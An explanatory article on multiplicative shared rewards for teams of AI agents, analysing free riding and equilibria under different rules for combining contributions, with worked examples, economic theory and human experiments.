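# How multiplicative shared rewards shape cooperation, free riding and sabotage among AI agents

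## What a multiplicative shared reward is

A multiplicative shared reward is a rule for scoring AI agents that work as a team. Each agent earns a score for its own task, and the designer multiplies that score by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the whole team does. An agent that does excellent work on a failing team therefore gets a low reward. The rule is one kind of shared reward, and researchers use shared rewards to train groups of language models to work together.

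Suppose four coding agents share a repository, the common store of a project's code. Each agent has its own list of features to build, and the designer scores it only on the features it finishes. The repository also needs upkeep, such as repairing unreliable tests, deleting dead code and updating libraries. If a round of repairs lowers the score of the agent that does it by 0.10 and later raises every agent's score, including its own, by 0.05, the team gains 0.10 overall, but the agent that did the repairs loses 0.05. This would be true for any of the four, so each would score higher by leaving the tests broken than by repairing them itself.

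Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from shared work while leaving it to others. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) restates the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of the problem for AI agents. An effort is worthwhile for the team when it adds more to the team's output than the agent gives up to make it. An agent that receives only a share of the increase may decline to make it, because that share can be smaller than what the agent gives up. In Malenfant's text game for two agents, one agent can answer an easy question for a local reward of 0.35, or forgo that reward and lose another 0.10 to uncover a hazard that threatens its teammate. Uncovering the hazard thus means giving up 0.45, and the team success that follows is worth 1.00 to the pair. An agent with a 40% share of that success does better to leave the hazard hidden, although the pair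 then misses a net gain of 0.55. With a share above 45%, the agent does better to uncover it.

If all four coding agents neglect the tests, none of them gains by being the only one to start repairs. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can give the agents less in total than cooperation would. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a game whose equilibrium gives the players a total of 2, while cooperation would give them 6. Changing the reward changes which choices form an equilibrium, which is the reason to include the team's condition in each agent's score.

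### Four rewards for the same agent

An agent's individual score is *u*, and team health, *H*, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the team is doing. The designer could reward each agent on *u* alone, or give every agent the same reward, *H* (a fully shared reward). An additive shared reward, *R* = *u* + *wH*, adds team health with some weight *w*. The multiplicative shared reward is *R* = *u* × *H*. For an agent with an individual score of 0.8, and with *w* set to 1, the four rewards are as follows.

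| Reward | When *H* = 0.9 | When *H* = 0.2 | Value of a point of health | Value of a point of own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, *R* = *u* | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Fully shared, *R* = *H* | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive, *R* = *u* + *wH* | 1.70 | 1.00 | *w* | 1 |
| Multiplicative, *R* = *u* × *H* | 0.72 | 0.16 | *u* | *H* |

The last two columns show how the reward changes when one quantity rises and the other stays fixed. Under multiplication, each extra point of health adds *u* to the reward, and each extra point of the agent's own score adds *H*.

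Multiplication does not necessarily make an agent care more about the team. The fall in health from 0.9 to 0.2 lowers this agent's reward by 0.70 under addition and by 0.56 under multiplication, because *w* is larger than *u*. The two rules differ in how much they reward private success when the team fails. Under addition, the agent keeps the 0.80 from its own score whatever happens to the repository. Under multiplication, raising its own score by 0.1 adds 0.09 to its reward when health is 0.9, but only 0.02 when health is 0.2.

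An agent has the most reason to do shared work when team health is low and its own score is high. Suppose an agent with an individual score of 0.8 can give up 0.1 of it to raise health by 0.1. At *H* = 0.2 the trade raises its reward from 0.16 to 0.21, but at *H* = 0.9 the same trade lowers its reward from 0.72 to 0.70. The agent gains when health rises by a sufficiently larger percentage than its own score falls. An agent with an individual score of 0.1, in a team at *H* = 0.2, would lose by giving up even half its score for the same improvement in health, because its reward would fall from 0.020 to 0.015. An agent whose own score stays at zero gains nothing from better team health.

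A fully shared reward would replace the individual score and align all the agents at once. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that when all players receive the same payoff, maximising the shared reward also maximises total welfare, though the agents still have to settle on the same best outcome. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used a fully shared reward in *Avalon-M1*, where they trained one language model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. They add up the rewards that all the agents in the organisation earn and credit every agent with the total, without estimating individual contributions.

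The drawback is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared result. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a single run by a team looking for contradictions. Under a team reward, a member that made only wrong claims receives as much as the members that found something. If each member is rewarded for its own success instead, two members that report the same finding both receive the full reward for it. Multiplying individual score by team health would give nothing to a member with no correct claims, but two members with the same finding would still both be rewarded for it, with each reward scaled down by *H*.

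A multiplicative reward also doesn't show which agents did the upkeep. If an agent works exactly as before but its teammates let health decline, its reward drops from 0.72 to 0.16. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured how fast this kind of noise grows with team size when the reward is fully shared. An estimate that isolates one agent's contribution was 0.41 times as noisy as the shared reward in a team of three, and 0.09 times as noisy in a team of nine.

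Estimating contributions is also hard because reasonable methods disagree. In a warehouse example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, three agents move pallets. Without the third agent, the team would move 10 fewer pallets, so one method credits that agent with 10. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble, credits it with 6.67.

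### From reward to learning

A reward shapes an AI agent mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number (the reward), and the training procedure makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. It adjusts the model according to each attempt's advantage, which is how much better the attempt scored than those it is compared with. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common group-based version, which samples several attempts from the same starting point, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by a measure of the rewards' spread.

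Suppose an agent makes two attempts. In the first, it scores 0.9 on its own task and leaves health at 0.5. In the second, it scores 0.6 and brings health to 0.9. If the reward is the task score alone, the first attempt has the positive advantage. If the reward is the task score multiplied by health, the attempts earn 0.45 and 0.54, so training reinforces the second.

This works only because health differed between the two attempts. If the designer measures health once a day and applies the same figure to every attempt in the group, dividing by the spread cancels it. Attempts with individual scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 then get identical advantages whether *H* is 0.9 or 0.2, and the agent learns nothing about upkeep. At *H* = 0, every reward in the group is zero and there is no signal. Zarov and colleagues discard groups in which all the rewards are equal. A designer who multiplies by team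 health therefore has to measure it separately for each attempt, and soon enough afterwards to detect the effect of the agent's own upkeep.

### How contributions become team health

The formula does not specify how *H* is determined. An agent's upkeep, *e*, is the share of its effort that goes to team health. A combination rule, which economists call the technology or the social composition function, turns the upkeep of all the agents into one number.

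Under summation, the shared reward is the sum or average of the members' contributions, as when colleagues chip in for a leaving present and every coin counts the same. One version of the reward in *COSAC* (2026) works this way. Four small language models answer science questions in turn, and the team's score is the average correctness of their answers.

Under a weakest-link rule, the lowest contribution sets the result. For example, if householders along a river each maintain their own stretch of the flood bank, the water comes in at the lowest point. Malenfant's game has this structure because the team succeeds only if every agent picks the right final action.

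A best-shot rule counts only the highest contribution. On a picnic, for example, one person with a corkscrew is enough. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, count their team of language models as successful if at least one member reaches the correct answer. They argue against using a sum, because it would make a team worth more just for being larger, and against using an average, because it would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately and then argue its way to a consensus.

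The choice matters a lot. Suppose the four coding agents put 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 of their effort into upkeep, and each agent's individual score is the effort it has left.

| Combination rule | Team health | Rewards (*u* × *H*), most upkeep to least |
|---|---|---|
| Summation (average) | 0.3 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.24, 0.30 |
| Weakest-link | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Best-shot | 0.6 | 0.24, 0.36, 0.48, 0.60 |

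Team health multiplies every agent's score by the same number, so it doesn't change how agents rank within the team. Multiplication can stop an agent from prospering while its team fails, but in this set-up the agent that does no upkeep always earns the most if anyone earns anything. Whether an agent would gain by contributing more depends instead on how its own reward would change, and here the three rules lead to quite different equilibria.

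### Relatives of the formula

The additive version is well established. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of agents in which one writes code and the other writes tests for it. Both receive a team reward, the share of trusted tests that the finished program passes. The coder also earns a local reward for its own code, and the tester earns one when a reference program known to be correct passes its tests. The researchers weighted the team and local rewards equally and did not tune the weights further. *MAS-OPD* (2026) uses the same sum for most of the reinforcement-learning methods it compares itself with, and the team reward alone for the rest. A tester that writes correct tests still collects its full local reward from this sum when the finished program passes no trusted tests. Under *u* × *H*, with the pass rate as team health, it would get nothing. That would give the tester a useful reason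 to help the coder if it can, but would otherwise punish it arbitrarily.

Malenfant and Richards added a weakest-link team bonus to individual rewards. Agents in a simple grid world each earn a reward for unlocking their own door, and a larger collective reward if every door opens. There is only one key, so each agent has to drop it for the next, and the others cannot observe this. An agent that keeps the key after opening its own door still gets its individual reward but loses the bonus. If the two rewards were multiplied, it would lose both.

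The reward that Jha and colleagues use to train their swarm is a true product of two factors. One is a gate, equal to 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the other is an efficiency factor that shrinks as the team uses up its allowance of tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates. A team that succeeds on half its allowance receives 0.875, and one that succeeds using all of it receives 0.75. A team that fails receives nothing, however few tokens it used, so any success earns more than any failure. Unlike in *u* × *H*, both factors describe the team, and every member gets the same reward. Members have no individual scores for the gate to preserve or cancel, so none can raise its own reward at the team's expense. The experiments also included a version with individual rewards, which undermined cooperation.

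Nash welfare multiplies the returns of all the agents together. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the geometric mean, which is the product of *n* returns raised to the power 1/*n*. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) uses the plain product of each player's gain over a fallback payoff. Both versions favour balanced returns. For example, returns of 10 and 0 have a higher sum than returns of 4 and 4, but their geometric mean is 0 rather than 4. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trained groups in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only while someone cleans a river, and compared the group with the largest harvest to the one with the highest Nash welfare. The first group picked 1,405 apples and the second picked 1,353, but their Nash welfare was 65 and 270 because the first group divided its apples far less evenly.

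Nash welfare and *u* × *H* both multiply, but they direct effort differently. With returns of 0.8 and 0.2, Nash welfare is 0.40. Adding 0.1 to the poorer agent's return raises it to 0.49, while adding 0.1 to the richer agent's raises it only to 0.42. Under *u* × *H*, an agent has a stake in a poor teammate only through that teammate's effect on team health. A designer could give agents a stake in every teammate's score by making *H* the geometric mean of all the scores. In a team of four, a 1% improvement in an agent's own score would then raise its reward by about 1.25%, and a 1% improvement in a teammate's score would raise it by about 0.25%, so an agent's own score would still count five times as much as any one teammate's.

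The phrase "system health" also has an unrelated use in this literature. *Health-Informed Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) uses it for the condition of each robot in a team, from 1 for fully working to 0 for destroyed. The method multiplies a robot's learning update by that robot's health, so that training draws less on moments when the robot could no longer carry out its chosen action. This nearly reverses *u* × *H*, because the health belongs to the individual and the return to the team. The multiplication also changes how much the robot learns and leaves the reward unchanged.

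*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes the closest formula to *u* × *H*, for runs in which the team succeeds. Each agent receives its share of the credit times the system's overall score, which also lies between 0 and 1. The resemblance is partly notational, because the share is the agent's Shapley value divided by the system score, so multiplying by that score returns the Shapley value. The shares also sum to one, so the agents divide a fixed pool, whereas under *u* × *H* one agent's individual score can rise without reducing anyone else's reward. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments. A non-exhaustive search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that trains agents on exactly *u* × *H*.

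## How the rule for combining contributions changes free riding

The earlier comparison of combination rules took each agent's upkeep as given. Now suppose that *n* agents each choose their own upkeep, *e*, at the same time, and that each maximises its own reward. As before, an agent's individual score is the effort it has left, 1 − *e*, so its reward is *R* = (1 − *e*) × *H*.

A point of health is worth the agent's own score, 1 − *e*, and a point of that score is worth *H*. The agent therefore gains from doing more upkeep as long as 1 − *e*, multiplied by the amount that one more unit of upkeep adds to health, is larger than *H*. The combination rule determines how much that unit adds.

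### Solving the model for each rule

When health is the average of everyone's upkeep, each unit of upkeep from one agent adds 1/*n* to health. An agent stops adding upkeep when (1 − *e*)/*n* = *H*. If all agents choose the same *e*, then *H* = *e*, so *e* = 1/(*n* + 1). With four agents, each puts 0.2 of its effort into upkeep and earns 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If all four chose 0.5, each would earn 0.25. But an agent whose three teammates are at 0.5 earns the most by dropping to zero. Health then falls only from 0.5 to 0.375, while the agent's own score doubles from 0.5 to 1, so its reward rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

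The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of everyone's upkeep, leads to the same upkeep of 0.2. Under the average, an agent cuts its upkeep by half a unit for every unit its teammates add, until it reaches zero, but under the geometric mean it chooses 0.2 whatever its teammates do, as long as they all do some upkeep.

A designer might also use the plain product, without taking the root. A 1% cut in one agent's upkeep then lowers health by 1%, compared with about 0.25% under the geometric mean with four agents. Each agent chooses its upkeep *e* to maximise (1 − *e*) × *e*, which gives *e* = 0.5. This is more upkeep than under the geometric mean, but health is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, and each agent earns 0.031. If all four chose 0.8, each would earn 0.082.

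Under both kinds of product, if two or more agents do no upkeep, health is zero and no single agent can raise it, so collapse is also an equilibrium. A minimum value for *H* would keep rewards above zero, but it would not give any single agent a reason to start doing upkeep.

Under the weakest-link rule, an agent never gains by doing more than its least active teammate, because the extra adds nothing to health. When all agents contribute the same amount, and that amount is 0.5 or less, an agent also doesn't gain by doing less, because every unit it cuts lowers health by a full unit. Any shared level from 0 to 0.5 is therefore an equilibrium. The best of these equilibria gives each agent 0.25, and the worst gives each agent nothing.

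Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, so a second contributor's effort is wasted. In equilibrium, one agent spends half its effort on upkeep and earns 0.25, while its three teammates do no upkeep and earn 0.5 each. The team's total reward would be largest if one agent spent all its effort on upkeep, but that agent would have an individual score of zero and earn nothing.

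The table shows these results for four agents. The figures are original calculations from the model, not findings from a published study. The rows for the two products leave out the collapse at zero.

| Combination rule | Upkeep in equilibrium | Team health | Reward | Outcome with the largest team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 each | 0.2 | 0.16 each | 0.5 each, earning 0.25 each |
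| Geometric mean | 0.2 each | 0.2 | 0.16 each | 0.5 each, earning 0.25 each |
| Plain product | 0.5 each | 0.0625 | 0.031 each | 0.8 each, earning 0.082 each |
| Lowest (weakest-link) | Any common level from 0 to 0.5 | Same as upkeep | 0 to 0.25 each | 0.5 each, earning 0.25 each |
| Highest (best-shot) | One agent at 0.5, three at 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 for the contributor, 0.5 for the others | One agent at 1, earning 0, and three at 0, earning 1 each |

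Multiplying rewards by team health does not by itself end free riding. The best outcome is an equilibrium only under the weakest-link rule, which also has many other equilibria.

When contributions are averaged, larger teams also earn less at equilibrium. The reward falls from 0.16 with four agents to 0.09 with nine, while the best possible reward stays at 0.25. The team's total upkeep is *n*/(*n* + 1), so even a hundred agents together do less upkeep than one agent working on it full time.

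That may still be enough if the amount of upkeep needed doesn't grow with the team, as with a repository that needs the same care however many agents use it. Suppose health is the total of everyone's upkeep, up to a maximum of 1. Four agents still choose 0.2 each, but health is now 0.8 and each earns 0.64, compared with 0.75 in the best case. With a hundred agents, each would earn 0.98, compared with a best case of 0.99. Free riding under summation is a serious problem mainly when each additional agent increases the upkeep needed.

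### Hirshleifer's argument

The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the three rules in 1983. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks describes Hirshleifer's main example, a low-lying island called Anarchia where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. As with the river's flood bank, the lowest stretch sets everyone's protection, so an islander who saves on building loses protection too. With summation, the same islander could build nothing and still benefit from the neighbours' dykes.

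Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* summarises Hirshleifer's results. The weakest-link rule has a range of equilibria with equal contributions, from zero up to a maximum that depends on one person's tastes. Under summation, the shortfall from the efficient amount grows as more people join. Under the best-shot rule, it is generally efficient for only the people with the lowest costs to contribute. Hirshleifer expected free riding to be mildest under the weakest-link rule and worst under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987) reports laboratory results that agree.

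The favourable view of the weakest-link rule depends on which equilibrium people reach. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the original paper, redraws the diagram for two people. Their best replies coincide along a whole line of equal contributions, and Hirshleifer took the top of that line as the outcome because everyone prefers it. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) points out that experiments have not supported this way of choosing between equilibria.

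Cornes and Hartley also offer a theoretical reason for doubt. They study people who split an income between private spending and a public good. Their family of rules for combining contributions includes the sum, with rules on one side that approach the minimum and rules on the other that approach the maximum. The model *R* = (1 − *e*) × *H* is a special case in which the payoff is private spending multiplied by the public good (Cobb–Douglas preferences). For rules between the sum and the minimum, Cornes and Hartley find a single equilibrium with a positive supply of the public good. Rules between the sum and the maximum typically have several.

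They then let the rule approach the exact minimum to see which of the many weakest-link equilibria the single equilibrium approaches. It is usually not the best one. Every rule in this part of the family gives an equilibrium contribution of 1/(*n* + 1), the same as the average, which is 0.2 in the model with four agents. This is because, when everyone contributes equally, one agent's extra unit has the same proportional effect on health under each rule. A health score that smoothly approximates the minimum would therefore bring back the free riding seen under the average, although agents gain less from undercutting their teammates as the approximation gets closer.

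Hirshleifer's correction mentions another set of intermediate rules, which rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give the smaller ones more weight. For four agents, the weights might be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If all four contribute the same amount, an agent that cuts its contribution becomes the lowest contributor, so the cut is weighted at 0.4, while an agent that raises its contribution becomes the highest, so the increase is weighted at only 0.1. In the model, these weights make any common level from about 0.09 to 0.29 an equilibrium. Extra weight on the lowest contributor therefore allows outcomes both better and worse than 0.2.

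Letting agents move in turn can remove this uncertainty. Varian shows that if one agent moves first under the weakest-link rule and the other can see its choice, the only equilibrium is the best one, because the first agent knows the second will match it. With summation, taking turns leaves reliability unchanged or lowers it. The multiplicative reward behaves in the same way. For example, two agents whose upkeep is averaged would each choose 1/3 if they moved together, and each would earn 0.22. If one moves first, it does nothing, because it knows the other will respond with 0.5. The first then earns 0.25 and the second 0.125. Coding agents that can see each other's changes to a repository often move in turn like this.

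Brooks has a more basic objection to the island example. An islander who wants more protection can build a dyke around their own land, including the inland side, and stay dry when the neighbour's coast floods. Protection is then no longer the same for everyone. A coding agent could similarly keep private copies of the libraries it needs. This might protect its individual score but not its reward, because the designer would still multiply that score by the team's lowest contribution. The formula can therefore create a weakest-link problem even when the team's work doesn't have one.

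These results describe agents that have already found their best replies. López de Aberasturi Gómez, Sierra and Sabater-Mira (2024), in *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game*, tested whether simple learning agents can find them by trial and error. In their game, which builds on Cornes and Hartley's, each agent chooses what percentage of its time to give to the team's task. The agents start with no knowledge of the game, keep a running estimate of what each choice earns, and pick the choices with higher estimates more often. In over 140 experiments, the team productivity they settled on matched the predicted equilibrium almost perfectly.

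Teams with similar skills did better on tasks where the weakest members mattered most, and teams with mixed skills did better where the strongest members mattered most. On additive tasks, the mix of skills made no difference. The learners in these experiments are far simpler than language models, and their payoff is not *u* × *H*, so the results support the general approach more than the particular numbers in the table. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) could be used for a closer test, because its twenty environments let researchers change how agents are rewarded without changing the rest of the game.

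### Adding instead of multiplying

The additive reward, *R* = (1 − *e*) + *w* × average(*e*), makes the choice all-or-nothing. A unit of upkeep always takes 1 from the agent's reward and returns *w*/*n*, so the agent puts all its effort into upkeep if *w* is larger than *n* and none if *w* is smaller. The team as a whole gains *w* from the same unit, so upkeep is worthwhile for the team whenever *w* is above 1. With four agents and *w* = 3, nobody contributes and each earns 1, although each would earn 3 if they all contributed fully. An agent that contributed nothing while the others contributed fully would earn 3.25.

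Under multiplication, by contrast, agents give up less by doing upkeep when the team is in worse condition. This is why the average gives 0.2 where an additive reward with a low weight gives zero. It also means agents lose the incentive for upkeep well before health is good.

A designer using the additive reward can fix the problem by raising *w* above the number of agents. Multiplying *H* by a constant doesn't help with the multiplicative reward, because it raises the benefit and the cost of upkeep by the same factor. The designer can instead raise *H* to a power *k*. If health is the average, the reward *u* × *H*ᵏ changes the Cobb–Douglas formula to *e* = *k*/(*n* + *k*). Setting *k* equal to the number of agents gives *e* = 0.5, which maximises *u* × *H* itself. The plain product in the table is the geometric mean raised to this power. Its agents choose 0.5, and the reward looks small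 only because the designer has raised health to the fourth power.

The exponent magnifies measurement errors. With four agents, overstating health by 5% would overstate the reward by 22%. The designer also has to know the combination rule to choose the right exponent. If health follows a weakest-link rule, an exponent of 4 extends the range of equilibria up to 0.8. At that level the agents neglect their own tasks, and *u* × *H* is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the same as when they neglected the upkeep.

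### Which agents do the upkeep

So far the agents have been equally good at their own tasks. Suppose instead that an agent with skill *s* has an individual score of *s* × (1 − *e*). Its reward is then *s* × (1 − *e*) × *H*. Because *s* multiplies the whole reward, it doesn't affect the best choice of *e*. A highly skilled agent gives up more of its own score for each unit of upkeep but gains more from better health, and these effects cancel.

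This division of labour doesn't maximise the total reward. Suppose one agent has a skill of 1, the other has a skill of 0.5, and health is the average of their upkeep. In equilibrium, both choose an upkeep of 1/3, and their rewards add up to 0.33. If the less skilled agent did only upkeep and the other did none, the total would be 0.50. But the less skilled agent would then earn zero, so it has no reason to accept that role.

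Skill no longer cancels out if upkeep itself reduces the agent's reward, for example through a charge for computing time. Suppose the agent's individual score is fixed at *u* and upkeep reduces its reward by *c* × *e*², so that each further unit reduces it by more than the last. With *R* = *u* × *H* − *c* × *e*² and health as the average, the agent chooses *e* = *u*/(2*nc*), up to the maximum of 1. For four agents and *c* = 0.25, this is half the agent's individual score, so an agent scoring 0.8 puts in 0.4 and one scoring 0.2 puts in 0.1. High scorers do more upkeep because they lose the most from poor health, regardless of how good they are at upkeep.

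Varian finds an even more lopsided result for agents that each value a working system and have a fixed cost per unit of effort. When efforts add up, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the rest free ride. This is inefficient if another agent has a lower cost. Under the weakest-link rule, the agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the system's reliability. Adding agents with varied costs therefore makes a system more reliable when efforts add up, because the team is more likely to include a low-cost agent, and less reliable under the weakest-link rule.

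Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled production in which workers' contributions are simply multiplied together. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the O-rings, malfunctioned. In the model, a product requires *n* tasks, and each worker's quality, *q*, is the expected share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's task. Output is proportional to all the *q*s multiplied together, and two mediocre workers can't replace a good one. Ten workers with a quality of 0.99 preserve about 90% of the value, while ten with a quality of 0.95 preserve about 60%.

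Workers' skill levels multiply together, so one worker's skill adds more to output when the others are skilled too. Firms with skilled staff therefore bid the most for other skilled workers, and workers of similar skill end up together. Workers also have less reason to make an effort when their colleagues are unskilled. In Kremer's example, halving quality in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, would cut both output and the value of being good at any other task by 75%. If employers can't observe skill perfectly, workers invest too little in it, and an economy can have several equilibria, some with high skill and some with low.

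None of this appears in the table's row for the plain product, where each agent chooses 0.5 regardless of its teammates, because upkeep there comes out of the agent's own work. Careless teammates therefore reduce the value of its upkeep and the value of its own score by the same proportion. If upkeep has a separate cost instead, careless teammates reduce the value of upkeep but not its cost, and Kremer's several equilibria return. Suppose four agents each have a fixed individual score of 0.8, upkeep costs 0.25 × *e*², and health is the plain product. Full upkeep is an equilibrium that earns each agent 0.55, and it is also the best outcome. No upkeep is an equilibrium too, and a third equilibrium, at about 0.79, is a tipping point. If all four start at 0.85 and repeatedly adjust to one another, they climb to full upkeep. If they start at 0.7, they fall to 0.55, then 0.26, then 0.03. Under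 the average, with the same costs, they would settle at 0.4 from any starting point.

The product is therefore a poor rule when upkeep competes with an agent's own task, and a better but riskier one when it doesn't. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024) study how strong a designer should make each member's incentives when contributions interact like this. They find that the best strength is proportional to the member's own marginal productivity and to a measure of how strongly its work complements that of productive colleagues. Under *u* × *H*, an agent's stake in health is its individual score, which may be only weakly related to either of these quantities.

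### Why sharing the whole output fails

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) explains why free riding is hard to remove by dividing rewards differently. Suppose a team's total output can be observed, but each member's effort cannot. If the members share all of the output among themselves, no way of dividing it makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

As in Malenfant's game, a member that receives only a share of what it adds may do too little. Each member would need a 100% share to receive the full benefit of a little more effort, but all the shares together must add up to 100%. Suppose that each unit of effort by any of four members adds 1 to output, and that effort *a* reduces the member's payoff by *a*²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, for an output of 4. With equal shares, a member receives only a quarter of what it adds, so it stops at 0.25, and output is 1.

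This leaves open whether some irregular rule, with sudden jumps in pay, could do better. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a proof that covers those rules too. Suppose output falls slightly short of the efficient level. Any member could have caused the shortfall, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. For small shortfalls, these cuts must total about *n* times the lost output. But if members always share exactly what they produce, their total pay can fall only by the lost output, which is too little to deter every member.

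A sharing rule can discourage free riding if it lets some of the output go unpaid. Border describes a scheme that pays each member a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. In the example with four members, the bonus could be 0.9. A member that slacks off saves at most 0.5 in effort and loses 0.9. The bonuses total 3.6 out of an output of 4, and if output falls short, the members get none of it. Holmström concluded that running such schemes is an important role for an owner outside the team. The scheme can still fail, because if everyone else does nothing, a single member would have to produce all 4 units, at an effort cost of 8, to earn the bonus.

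The multiplicative shared reward resembles a rule that divides the team's entire output among its members. The sum of *u* × *H* over all the agents equals the sum of their individual scores multiplied by health. If the designer values the team's work that way, each agent receives its own part of the total, and most of the benefit of its upkeep goes to its teammates. Holmström's theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the designer observes individual scores as well as the total, but the free riding has the same source.

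A designer of AI agents can set rewards more freely than a partnership can, because a training reward is only a number that nobody has to fund or share out. The exponent on *H* relies on this freedom, and so would a gate that replaces health with 1 if average upkeep reaches 0.5 and with 0 otherwise. In the model with four agents, everyone choosing 0.5 is an equilibrium under this gate, because any agent that did less would lose its whole reward. Everyone choosing zero is also an equilibrium, because a single agent can raise the average only to 0.25. A team that starts at zero would also get no training signal.

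Holmström's bonus scheme assumes that members don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that the scheme may fail to produce efficient effort when members are risk-averse. A "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is poor, can produce efficient effort in that case. Of the contracts that share out the whole output, it works under the widest range of conditions.

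### Choosing the size of the team

Another option is to change the number of agents. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) works out the best team size and reward together. Each agent receives a fixed amount plus *b* times a noisy measure of the team's total effort. Effort *e* costs the agent *ce*²/2. One more unit of effort raises the agent's expected reward by *b* whatever its teammates do, so it chooses *e* = *b*/*c*. Because *b* multiplies the total rather than a share of it, a larger team doesn't dilute the incentive, whereas it does under *u* × *H*.

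Noise limits the size of the team instead. Ray assumes that agents dislike variable pay and that the noise in the team measure grows more than proportionally with the number of agents. A large *b* exposes every agent to that noise, and the designer has to compensate them for it. So if the team size is fixed, the designer should lower *b* as noise increases. If the designer can also change the team size, they should use a smaller team, and *b* then falls by less.

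The best weight *b* doesn't depend on the basic level of noise variance if the variance is proportional to a power of team size, *n*ᵞ with γ above 1. The best weight is then (γ − 1)/γ times the value of a unit of effort. With γ = 2, it is half that value, and quadrupling the basic level of variance halves the best team size but leaves the weight unchanged. The paper's abstract presents the constant weight as a general result, but its proof shows that the weight is exactly constant only for noise of this form.

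The result also holds when the designer employs a supervising agent that spends resources on measuring the team more accurately. When measurement is worse, the designer in Ray's model shrinks the team and weakens the supervisor's incentives, because a smaller team needs less supervision. Matching the best supervisors with the best workers is also efficient, much as Kremer's firms match good workers with one another.

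Under *u* × *H*, the designer doesn't choose the weight. When upkeep has a separate cost and health is the average, a unit of upkeep is worth *u*/*n* to the agent, so the incentive weakens as the team grows, even if health is measured perfectly. Multiplying the health term by *n* would cancel the effect of team size in this case, because the cost of upkeep wouldn't change.

Ray's advice to adjust the team before the reward depends heavily on the assumptions about noise and risk. If each agent added its own independent error to the measure, the variance would grow only in proportion to team size, and the model would have no best team size. It would also have none if agents were indifferent to risk. Ray suggests that an AI agent might avoid variable pay because a very low payoff could use up its budget and shut it down. An agent trained simply to maximise its average reward has no such aversion,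 but noise still slows its learning, which the model leaves out. The model also treats all agents as identical, and Ray tested it with numerical simulations of its equations, not with trained agents.

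## What people do in summation, weakest-link and best-shot games

Economists have been testing these three rules on people since the 1980s. In a typical experiment, each member of a small group receives some money and privately decides how much to put into a shared account. The combination rule turns the contributions into a shared result that pays every member equally, and members keep whatever they didn't contribute. These payoffs add private earnings to the shared result, whereas *u* × *H* multiplies them, so the experiments provide evidence about similar rewards rather than the formula itself.

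People may contribute little out of selfishness or fear. Under summation, a selfish person gives nothing because keeping the money pays better whatever the others do. A fearful person would contribute if the others did, but expects them not to. Under the weakest-link rule, even a selfish person earns the most by matching the lowest contribution they expect from the others, so selfishness alone can't explain low contributions.

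### The three rules side by side

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had pairs of people play under the summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules. When the second player could see the first player's choice, the results strongly confirmed that free riding is mildest under the weakest-link rule and worst under the best-shot rule. When both players moved at once, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. This fits Varian's argument that moving one after the other helps under the weakest-link rule.

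Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015), in *Excludability*, compared the rules in larger groups whose members always moved at the same time. They put 272 students in Valencia into groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds, then for an unexpected ten more. In each round, a student had 50 cents, kept whatever they didn't contribute, and received twice the group's average, lowest or highest contribution, depending on the rule. The table shows the groups that played with no additional rules. Contributions are percentages of the 50 cents, and output is a percentage of the most the group could produce.

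| Combination rule | Contribution, first round | Contribution, last round | Contribution, all rounds | Team output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation (average) | 40% | 10% | 31% | 31% |
| Weakest-link | 42% | 17% | 22% | 13% |
| Best-shot | 62% | 25% | 35% | 79% |

Under summation, each cent contributed returns only half a cent to the contributor, so the only equilibrium is to give nothing. The students started well above that and gradually gave less. But when the game restarted, their contributions jumped from 18% back to 40% before falling again. If contributions had fallen only because the students were learning that giving nothing pays best, the restart should have made no difference.

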